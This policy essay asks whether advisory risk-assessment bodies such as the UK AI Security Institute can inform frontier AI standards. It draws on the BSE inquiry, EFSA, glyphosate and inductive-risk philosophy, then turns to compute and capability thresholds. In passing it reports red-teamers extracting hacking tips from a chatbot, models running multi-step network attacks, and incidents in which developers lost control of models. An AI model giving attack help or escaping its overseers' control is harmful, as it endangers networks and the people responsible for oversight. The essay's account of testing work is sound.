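# Can advisory risk-assessment bodies without statutory powers inform AI standards?

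## What do advisory risk-assessment bodies do?

An advisory risk-assessment body is a standing group of experts who study what harm a technology could do and report to the people who make the rules for it. The body can recommend action but cannot order it. Governments have relied on such bodies for decades in food safety, radiation protection and air quality. Since 2023 they have also set them up for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and its work on one model in the spring of 2026 is a reasonable example of what these bodies do.

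In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. In the same period its testers found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could work through a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need.

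AISI had no say in whether Anthropic released Mythos. Anthropic had already decided to hold the model back when the institute reported, and British law would have let the company release it the next day, whatever the findings. The institute tests models and passes the results to the developers. It does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. When its red team (staff who simulate attacks on AI systems) got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, it was up to OpenAI to fix the problem. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) likewise treats deployment as the companies' decision, saying that the institute's findings help them "make risk-aware deployment decisions".

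### Four terms and one example

Much of the argument about bodies like AISI turns on four terms, and a made-up case is the easiest way to tell them apart.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that criminals might use to break into company networks. Assessors build a practice network, switch off the model's trained refusals and let it attempt the break-in 100 times. It succeeds 30 times. *Risk assessment* is the work of estimating, from this result and whatever else the assessors know, what harm could occur outside the laboratory, how likely it is and how uncertain the estimate is. A little of the uncertainty is statistical, since with 100 attempts the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 22% to 40%. Most of it has other sources, such as the absence of security staff watching the practice network and the unknown number of criminals who would use the model.

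The same skill is useful to people who defend networks. Two pilots with frontier AI have helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in British government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). So somebody has to decide how much extra risk of break-ins to accept for better defence, and what to require of the developer. This is *risk management*, which means deciding which risks to accept and what to require, given costs, benefits and values. For example, officials might let only vetted customers use models that are too good at breaking in.

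The officials have to define "too good" before anyone can apply it, so they write a *standard*, a stated requirement or method, binding or voluntary, for judging a model or its developer. Under their standard, developers must run the practice-network test 100 times before release, with refusals off, and report the number of successes. The officials also set a *threshold*, the level at which an obligation begins or an activity must stop, at 20 successes. The model succeeded 30 times, so only vetted customers get it. If the officials had set the threshold at 50, the developer could have sold the model to anyone, even though every figure in the assessment would have been the same.

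The UK has an official body, AISI, that assesses frontier models, but no official threshold for acceptable risk. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report of 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. Developers therefore set their own. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the evidence: developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different thresholds and each judges whether its own systems pass. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new, separate regulator to enforce the result.

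### What "statutory powers" can mean

People who complain that an advisory body lacks statutory powers may mean any of four things, and a body can have one without the others.

A *founding law* creates a body and fixes its tasks, so changing either takes new legislation. AISI has no founding law. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it as the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave it its present name in a speech in Munich in February 2025. The accompanying release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech but also stated that the institute's work would not change. Kyle did not need Parliament's consent for the new name or for any change in the work. An earlier government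 plan would have made the institute's position more secure. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports of a bill to turn it into an arm's-length body, but in November 2026 the Commons committee still found no legislative framework for frontier AI.

An *evidence power* is a legal power to require documents, answers or access to a model, with a penalty for refusal. AISI instead uses voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and can withdraw. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on the developers' goodwill. Developers may not be free to decide alone whether to grant access. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) mentions reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked two of them to withhold new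 models from British testers. Even with access to a finished model, the institute's researchers do not learn how developers train their most capable systems.

The body that assesses risks need not be the one with the power to gather evidence. In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a hostile commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make them test their models. Miller, who thinks the Bill is too weak, describes in *Cyber security* a power to gather information after an incident resulting from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The two readings differ widely on scope, but in both the power belongs to the government, and neither writer mentions a power for AISI.

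A *duty to respond* requires a decision-maker to answer advice publicly and give reasons for departing from it. The adviser still cannot make anyone follow the advice, but ignoring it becomes visible and somewhat awkward. A duty on ministers would cover the decisions they take, such as where to set a threshold, but not decisions to release frontier AI models, which the companies that build them currently make. To cover release decisions, the duty would have to fall on developers.

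The last kind is a *power to bind*, which lets a body impose requirements itself. A body with this power over developers is a regulator, even if it is called an adviser. The Commons committee wants the new regulator to be separate from AISI and able to delay or prohibit deployment and pause high-risk training.

Other fields combine these supports in ways that the phrase "statutory powers" does not capture. An air-accident investigator, for instance, can typically demand wreckage and testimony but cannot ground an airline, so it has some powers without being a regulator.

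### Five bodies compared

AISI began in the UK's science and technology department and is still part of the government. It has roughly 100 staff and £360 million in public funding. It tests leading models before and after release for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, and shares its findings with developers and national security officials.

Its American counterpart has been renamed twice. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that in September 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By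 mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work carries the name CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks including testing models under voluntary agreements, helping industry to develop voluntary standards, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The last is a policy goal, which is an odd task for a body that does measurement work.

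By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give the centre permanent legal standing, but none had passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre has since lost another director and stopped publishing its research, and that officials there have been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* similarly reports a plan to move three senior staff there, citing a White House official.

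The EU Scientific Panel has the firmest legal basis of the five. Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides for it, and a 2025 implementing regulation sets out how it works. The European Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, on which models to classify as posing systemic risk and how to evaluate them. They can also send a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that allows the Commission to use its own investigative powers. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

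The International AI Safety Report, a recurring publication backed by a panel of experts, reviews existing research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides its secretariat. Kyle (2025) enclosed the first full edition in a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, a typical example of how the report reaches decision-makers.

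The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution on 26 August 2025 to give governments a shared scientific assessment. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government or company. They presented a preliminary report to governments in Geneva in July 2026 and plan a fuller one for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

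| Body | Founding law | Evidence power | Duty to respond to its advice | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | No | No | No |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | No, as of May 2026 | No | No | No |
| EU Scientific Panel | Yes, Article 68 of the AI Act | No, but a qualified alert lets the Commission use its own | None in the Commission's description of the panel | No |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | No | No |
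| UN panel | Yes, by General Assembly resolution | No | No | No |

The two founding instruments differ in legal force. The AI Act is binding law, and it sets up the panel alongside an office that can investigate companies. The General Assembly can create a panel and give it tasks by resolution, but the resolution is only a recommendation to member states, so it could not compel a government to answer the panel or a company to share its files.

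Legal support is also a poor guide to how much evidence a body has gathered so far. AISI and CAISI have none of the four kinds of legal support, yet they have had access to unreleased models, while the EU panel, which has a statutory basis, got its members only in mid-2026. Not every body needs the same support, either. An evidence power would matter a great deal to AISI and CAISI, whose work depends on access to models, but less to the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel, which mostly synthesise other people's research.

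### One question or three

Whether advisory risk-assessment bodies can inform AI standards depends on three things, and a body can do well on one and badly on another.

Experts can cite an advisory body's finding widely without any standard, threshold or release changing because of it. The Commons committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments of a model differ. An independent assessment would be most useful in those cases.

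The advice also has to be believable. If the developer decides which model the testers see and for how long, and the testers keep much of their research private, as AISI does, outsiders have to take part of the result on trust. Whether advice is believable is separate from whether it is used, since a government can rely heavily on findings that nobody else can check.

Moving an adviser closer to the decision-maker may make its advice more likely to be used but less independent. Critics of CAISI's new reporting line fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect closeness to the White House to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and they may well be right. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global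 Governance* that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones.

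## Can risk analysis be separated from standard-setting?

The conflict that Oweke described, between advice that fits political realities and advice that scientists can endorse, is an old one in chemical safety. In the 1970s American agencies began to regulate many substances that might cause cancer or other chronic illness. The evidence was clear for a few, such as asbestos, but limited and indirect for many more. Decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde and other substances led to bitter disputes, and scientists, manufacturers and public-interest groups all criticised the agencies' risk assessments. Some critics wanted a separate organisation to take over the assessments from the regulators, and Congress ordered a study of the idea.

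### The American answer in 1983

The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The Council is the body through which the US National Academy of Sciences advises the federal government. The report's 14-member committee included academics, a trade-union official and an employee of a chemical company.

The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. If a solvent has leaked into drinking water, assessors first ask whether it causes a particular illness (*hazard identification*), then how the probability of illness changes with the dose (*dose-response assessment*). They estimate how much of the solvent people drink, with or without controls on the leak (*exposure assessment*). Finally, they describe the resulting risk to people and its uncertainty (*risk characterisation*). Deciding whether to make the polluter clean up the water, and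 how thoroughly, is part of risk management.

Assessors have to fill many gaps in these steps by inference. Suppose 10% of rats get tumours from a high dose of the solvent, and people drink a thousandth of that dose for their size. If the risk is proportional to the dose, about 1 person in 10,000 will get a tumour from it. If the risk is proportional to the square of the dose, about 1 in 10 million will, and if small doses do nothing, no one will. Experiments can rarely show which relationship is right, because even if rats never got tumours for any other reason, a laboratory would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a single tumour at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

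An assessor still has to pick a curve, and the choice depends partly on biology and partly on how cautious to be. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader social and economic choices in risk management, and it blamed at least some of the controversy on people blurring the two. An agency is making risk-assessment policy when it assumes proportional risk because the data are poor and it prefers to err towards safety. If it chose the squared curve because the clean-up would be expensive, it would be making a risk-management decision inside the estimate, where nobody could see it.

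The committee recommended that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing risks and choosing what to do about them. It also recommended that they put each assessment in writing, explain why they chose one inference over another, and have independent scientists review the major assessments. But it advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation, mainly because the basic problem was a shortage of knowledge about the hazards, which reorganising would not fix. It also expected a separate organisation to respond less well to what regulators needed and when. Assessors and managers have to talk to each other, for instance about which controls are under consideration, because the exposure estimate depends on those controls.

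The evidence for this advice was fairly weak, as the committee acknowledged. It compared four agencies with different degrees of separation and found no clear advantage in any arrangement. But the agencies differed in their laws, staff and history, and they kept changing, so the comparison could easily have missed a real advantage. The argument about data is better, but it covers only one way an assessment can go wrong. Even with adequate data, an assessor may be swayed by an employer who prefers a particular answer.

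### Southwood and mad cow disease

British officials faced that second problem a few years later. Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In April 1988 ministers appointed a small working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, they asked it to "examine and advise on the implications of BSE" for animal health and any possible risk to human health. Advice on implications can mean an estimate of the danger, recommendations for action, or both, and Southwood's group gave both.

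The working party gave ministers its report on 9 February 1989. It judged that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. It had already advised the government to destroy cattle with symptoms, and now advised manufacturers to keep certain offal out of baby food. It did not recommend keeping the brains and spinal cords of apparently healthy cattle out of other food, although cattle can carry the disease for years before they show symptoms.

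There was little reason to keep the offal from babies unless it was unsafe, and in that case adults were eating unsafe food too. The scientists treated the two groups differently partly because they had considered what was practicable as well as what was dangerous. Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone recount in *BSE: Risk, Science, and Governance* (2005) that Southwood later explained the lack of a wider ban partly by what he thought the agriculture ministry would accept. A wider ban would have cost the meat industry money, and the ministry was responsible for that industry as well as for the safety of its products.

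In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new human illness, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which has since killed more than 170 people in Britain. An inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips then reviewed what officials and scientists had done, taking into account what was known at the time. Ministers told Parliament in October 2000 that the inquiry's report ran to 16 volumes and about 4,000 pages (Hansard, 2000).

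The Phillips inquiry found that the government had not lied about BSE. Ministers and officials had believed the risk to people was remote and, anxious to prevent an overreaction, had run a campaign of reassurance that the inquiry called a mistake. The inquiry concluded that the Southwood working party had meant to recommend all reasonably practicable precautions against a remote risk, but had not made this reasoning clear in its report. It also criticised how the group had dealt with infected cattle that showed no symptoms. For years afterwards, officials cited the report as scientific proof that beef was safe, although it was a provisional opinion with a serious warning.

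Scientists can have good reason to consider practicability. Somebody had to ask whether slaughterhouses could remove spinal cords reliably, and Southwood's group was as capable of asking as anyone. The damage came from including the answer in the scientific advice without labelling it as a judgement about practicability. A minister who read that the scientists wanted no general offal ban could reasonably infer that they saw no scientific case for one. If the group had told him that a ban would reduce a small and very uncertain risk, and that it thought the trade would resist, he could have decided for himself whether to overrule the trade. The government did ban the offal from human food in November 1989, although Southwood's group had not recommended it. The ban was probably the most useful precaution of the period for consumers, even though slaughterhouses enforced it poorly at first.

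### Why the EU built a separate agency

BSE was also a European scandal. In 1997 an inquiry by the European Parliament accused the European Commission of putting the beef market ahead of public health, and the Commission moved its food-safety committees out of the departments responsible for agriculture and industry. In 2002 the EU's General Food Law, Regulation 178/2002, created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), a separate agency that assesses risks in the food chain and advises the Commission, the Parliament and the member states.

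EFSA cannot ban or approve anything. The Commission considered giving the agency risk-management powers, but objected in its White Paper of 2000 that an unelected body would be making political decisions. The General Food Law requires risk managers to take into account EFSA's opinions, other legitimate factors and, where the science is uncertain, the precautionary principle. The law's preamble lists the feasibility of controls among those other factors, so politicians were now officially responsible for a consideration that Southwood's group had included in its scientific assessment.

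The Americans and the Europeans reached different answers partly because they were worried about different failures. The National Research Council's committee saw that assessors had too little data, which separation would not have fixed. European politicians were dealing with a public that no longer trusted assessors who worked beside the people promoting beef. Separation helps somewhat with distrust because it removes an obvious motive for bias, but it doesn't ensure that the assessment is correct.

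British ministers responded differently to the same disease. The Food Standards Agency, which started work in 2000, handles both risk assessment and risk management, but outside the agriculture ministry. Both the British and European reforms took control of product assessment away from the department responsible for the industry's prosperity. For a new advisory body, this independence from the department may matter more than whether assessors and managers work in separate organisations.

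### The argument from inductive risk

Both designs assume that scientists can finish estimating a risk before anyone weighs the consequences. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they cannot. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner contrasted a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We should demand much more evidence that the drug is safe, only because we care more about preventing deaths than about preventing defective buckles. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

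A little arithmetic makes the argument more precise. Let *p* be the probability that a new AI model would give criminals serious help. If officials restrict a model that is in fact harmless, society loses benefits worth *B*. If they allow one that is in fact dangerous, it suffers a loss *L*. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

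If the loss from a dangerous release is nine times the loss from a needless restriction, officials should restrict the model once *p* passes 10%. If it is 99 times as large, they should act at 1%. A scientist who says only that the model is "safe" has therefore used some ratio of *L* to *B*, even if she has never thought about it and nobody elected her to choose it.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that the scientist need not accept or reject a hypothesis and can just report its probability. He pointed out that people use the same hypothesis for many decisions. A batch of vaccine might be pure enough for animals but not for children, so a scientist who "accepts" that it is pure cannot serve both decisions well. If she reports a probability, each user can apply their own values to it. This is a good reply, and it supports a practical rule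 that many advisory bodies could follow more often, which is to give a probability or a range instead of a verdict where possible.

Rudner had anticipated the objection that scientists can report probabilities without accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey did not think that holding a degree of belief meant accepting a further hypothesis about it. He seems to be right on this narrow point, because otherwise we would need evidence about our evidence without end.

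Heather Douglas made a more damaging rejoinder in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which examines the choices scientists make long before they have a probability to report. One of her cases was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists counted the tumours on slides of the rats' livers. Different experts later re-read the same slides and got different counts, because some of the growths were borderline. A pathologist who wrongly calls these growths malignant will overstate the danger, and one who wrongly calls them benign will understate it. Every later calculation, including *p*, starts from the pathologist's count.

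One reply to Douglas is to ask for more disclosure. The pathologist could report a count for each way of treating the borderline growths, and the statistician could run the analysis on all of them. Advisory bodies should do this for a few important choices, but they can't do it for every choice, because ten yes-or-no choices already give 1,024 versions of the result. A minister can't use 1,024 estimates, so someone has to decide which ones to show her. In many cases, including most frontier AI risks, scientists also have no agreed method for turning the evidence into a probability.

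So Jeffrey's division holds for the last step of an assessment but fails for some of the earlier steps. This doesn't make an assessment a matter of opinion. Values can properly influence how much evidence a scientist demands before she calls a growth malignant, but preferring a cheap weedkiller isn't evidence that it is harmless. Institutions have a narrower problem than the philosophy may suggest, which is to find the value choices that change an assessment's conclusion and get the right people to make them.

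### Glyphosate: one chemical, two verdicts

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard to people. Campaigners and manufacturers could each quote an official verdict, and many accused the other side's scientists of corruption or incompetence.

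Much of the disagreement arose because the two bodies had different tasks. IARC carries out hazard identification, the first of the National Research Council's four steps. It grades how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer under some circumstances, and doesn't estimate how many cancers it causes at the levels people are exposed to. In 2015 IARC put processed meat in the same group as tobacco because the evidence against both is strong, even though tobacco kills far more people. EFSA was advising on whether the EU should renew glyphosate's licence, so it had to work through all four steps. It looked at how much glyphosate people take in and set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

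IARC and EFSA also examined different substances and evidence. IARC considered both glyphosate and the commercial mixtures that contain it, and relied on publicly available studies. EFSA assessed only the active ingredient, because member states assess the finished products, and it drew on unpublished studies that manufacturers had supplied.

The difference in the questions the two bodies asked explains only part of the dispute. EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard, and the two bodies read some of the same evidence differently. IARC gave weight to findings that tumour rates in mice rose with the dose. European assessors discounted these results, partly because direct comparisons of dosed and undosed groups mostly showed no significant difference, and partly because undosed animals in earlier experiments had sometimes had similar rates. Nearly a hundred scientists, led by the statistician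 Christopher Portier, publicly took IARC's side. The disagreement illustrates Douglas's problem, because whether someone counts an ambiguous trend without confirmation from direct comparisons depends on how much they worry about missing a carcinogen relative to raising a false alarm.

A later finding supports the view that differences in the question asked explain much of the disagreement. In 2016 a joint expert meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to people through their diet. Another arm of the World Health Organization had already called glyphosate a probable carcinogen, but the two conclusions can both be true because they answer different questions.

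The decision on glyphosate remained with politicians. The Commission first proposed renewing the licence for up to 15 years, but after long opposition from some governments and the European Parliament, it settled for five years in 2017. EFSA had not changed its conclusion, so everybody could see that politicians, rather than scientists, had shortened the renewal.

### The working compromise

If value choices are unavoidable inside an assessment, one solution is to make the important ones beforehand and in public. A National Research Council committee proposed this in 1983 in the form of inference guidelines, which specify the method assessors should use when the data don't settle the matter, such as which curve to use when extrapolating from high doses to low ones. The committee wanted all federal agencies to use the same guidelines but be able to depart from them when unusual evidence justified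 it. Companies could then anticipate decisions, and agencies would not have to argue the same general question for every chemical. The committee also recommended a permanent scientific board to draft the guidelines and revise them as knowledge grew.

This leaves open who should choose the values. Under the 1983 proposal, scientists would have drafted the guidelines and agencies would have adopted them. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, later adopted principles under which risk managers, who are responsible for the decision, establish risk-assessment policy before the assessment begins. They do so in consultation with the assessors and other interested parties. I think most critics of expert rule would agree that Codex has the better arrangement, because a minister, unlike a toxicologist, can answer to voters for choosing caution.

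Two of the Council's later reports set out when assessors and managers should talk to each other. *Understanding Risk* (1996) dealt with assessments that were technically sound but did not answer the questions people had. It recommended that officials, scientists and the people affected discuss what the assessment should cover before the analysis starts, and talk again as results come in. *Science and Decisions* (2009), written for the Environmental Protection Agency, divided the process into three stages. Managers, assessors and interested parties first agree on the problem and the options for dealing with it. The assessors then do the analysis, and finally explain to the managers how each option would change the risk. The 2009 committee kept the 1983 distinction between assessment and management, and warned managers against steering the results.

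Southwood's working party would have had an easier job under these rules. Ministers could have told it at the start to assume that people might catch BSE until evidence showed otherwise, to describe what each precaution would achieve, and to leave the meat trade's objections to them. Someone would probably have asked at the final meeting why offal was considered unfit for babies but not for adults.

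The compromise has drawbacks. Nobody can write a policy for every borderline slide, so assessors still make many small judgements alone. Conversations between managers and assessors can let managers pressure the assessors, which is a good reason to keep a public record of them. Fixed defaults can also become scientifically outdated if nobody is responsible for revising them.

### What this means for AISI's trends report

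The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems, covering models released up to October 2025. On paper, it is a clear case of separating risk analysis from standard-setting. The accompanying press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the report as "not intended to make policy recommendations" and as neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world AI risks today. Yet the UK government plans to use it to inform policy decisions.

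Under the 1983 framework, most of AISI's report is hazard identification, in which testers establish what models can do under controlled conditions. Some of the work resembles dose-response assessment. In one experiment, people without expertise wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, and those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. To assess the risk, someone must also estimate how many people would try to misuse a model, what else would stop them and how much damage they could do. Officials may do this privately with the security services, but readers of the published report can't check those estimates, which a minister's preferences could affect more easily than the rest of the assessment. The government has kept the report separate from policy partly by having it stop before the risk assessment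 is complete.

Value choices remain even in the part that AISI did publish. The largest is which risks to test. The institute concentrates on areas critical to national security and public safety: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, models that act autonomously or escape human control, the strength of safeguards, and some effects on society, such as emotional dependence. The government had ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech when it renamed the institute. There are decent arguments for this list, since a small institute can't test everything and a biological attack could kill a great many people. But these arguments depend on which harms matter most, which no experiment can settle. The lack of bias results in the report therefore doesn't show that bias is a small problem.

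AISI also had to choose what to compare the models with. On its biology questions, experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%, and the best models exceeded them by up to 60%. If that means 60% of the experts' score, the best model got about 61%. A minister could fairly be told either that it did far better than the experts or that it got nearly four in ten questions wrong, but would form a different impression from each. The odds in the protocol experiment also need careful interpretation. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the group with AI did; if half had succeeded, the figure would be about 82%.

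The success rate at which a model counts as able to do a task is another such choice. AISI estimated how quickly cyber skills are improving from the length of task that a model completes half the time, a method it took from the research non-profit METR. A 50% threshold is a sensible convention for following a trend, but it may be a poor guide to danger when an attacker can easily try again. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten, if the attempts are independent. A company that wants a model to defend its network, though, would need it to work much more than half the time.

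The biology tests have a fairly close counterpart to Douglas's borderline slides. An AI judge scored the models' laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, and AISI treated any protocol scoring below 5 as infeasible because it lacked something essential. A lenient judge would raise false alarms, and a strict one would miss usable protocols. AISI checked the scores by having some of the protocols carried out in a real laboratory, which was rightly preferred to arguing about the cut-off. The extra data reduced the need for judgement, as the 1983 committee said it would.

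How much effort testers put into getting the best performance from a model is also a judgment about caution. In late 2024, adding the best available external software to a model raised its average success on a set of programming problems by almost 40%. Testers who use a basic set-up may therefore miss what a determined criminal could do with the same model. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do. That may be acceptable in a public overview, but a minister deciding whether a model can be released might well prefer an overestimate. A risk-assessment policy could require testers to spend a stated amount of effort on getting the best performance they can. Neither the press release nor the government's factsheet on the report contains such an instruction.

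Finally, a finding can be distorted after it leaves the scientists. AISI reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for certain categories of malicious request. It added that safeguards vary between models and that it had found weaknesses in every system it tested. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology kept those two warnings, but it turned the comparison of two models into a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations and wrote of "huge strides". This distortion was much smaller than that of Southwood's report, but it went in the same direction, and it came from a department that also has the job of promoting AI for economic growth.

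## How does a test result become a threshold?

A finding like AISI's comparison of safeguards doesn't affect a developer's obligations until somebody writes a rule that refers to it, and such a rule usually contains a threshold. Governments and companies have considered thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, and the harm it is likely to cause. People mostly care about the harm, but it is the hardest to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore proposes using computing power as a rough filter and capability as the main trigger for safety measures. It treats estimated risk as the ideal basis for a decision, but one that nobody can yet measure reliably.

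### Thresholds on computing power

A *compute threshold* applies to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* quotes the same figure from RTR, an Austrian regulator.

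The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The Commission presumes that a model above the threshold is as capable as the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the EU Scientific Panel. It has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act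 After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

American states have set thresholds ten times higher than the European one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and so does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Llama 3 405B is therefore above the European threshold and below the American ones. The states' number also appeared in a 2023 federal executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. Both numbers are attempts to pick out the largest models of their time, and neither marks the point at which models become dangerous.

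Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can forecast it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But better training methods produce the same capability with fewer operations. Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) therefore requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when improved algorithms or hardware have made it outdated. The Commission has said that it could add others.

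The Commission has been slow to change the threshold or to designate models below it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold appears to have survived the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, since DATUREX's August copy of Article 51, *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, still gives 10^25. The Commission does not seem to have publicly named any model it has designated below that threshold.

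Scientific advice can't settle this dispute alone, because progress in training methods supports both sides. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models should rise as the frontier advances, while one meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger should fall, because each year a developer can build an equally dangerous model with less compute. An advisory body can report what models near the threshold can do, but legislators should decide which purpose the threshold serves. The EU's wording about "the most advanced models" mostly supports the first.

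### Thresholds on capability

A *capability threshold* describes an ability that triggers extra precautions once a model has it. Companies have written most of them. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework puts a model at the "High" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably hardened targets. The company must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing such a model. California's law requires the largest developers to publish the capability thresholds they use for catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the thresholds.

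Capability is a much better guide to harm than compute. AISI tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one did better on a simulated network attack. Both would almost certainly fall on the same side of any compute threshold in use.

But a capability threshold does not account for how many people would misuse the model, or how well their targets could defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues examined company policies in 2024 and found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and rarely how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict when something else would prevent the harm. A threshold may also be too vague to test. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether a network is "reasonably hardened", and therefore about whether OpenAI's definition covers a model.

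### Thresholds on risk

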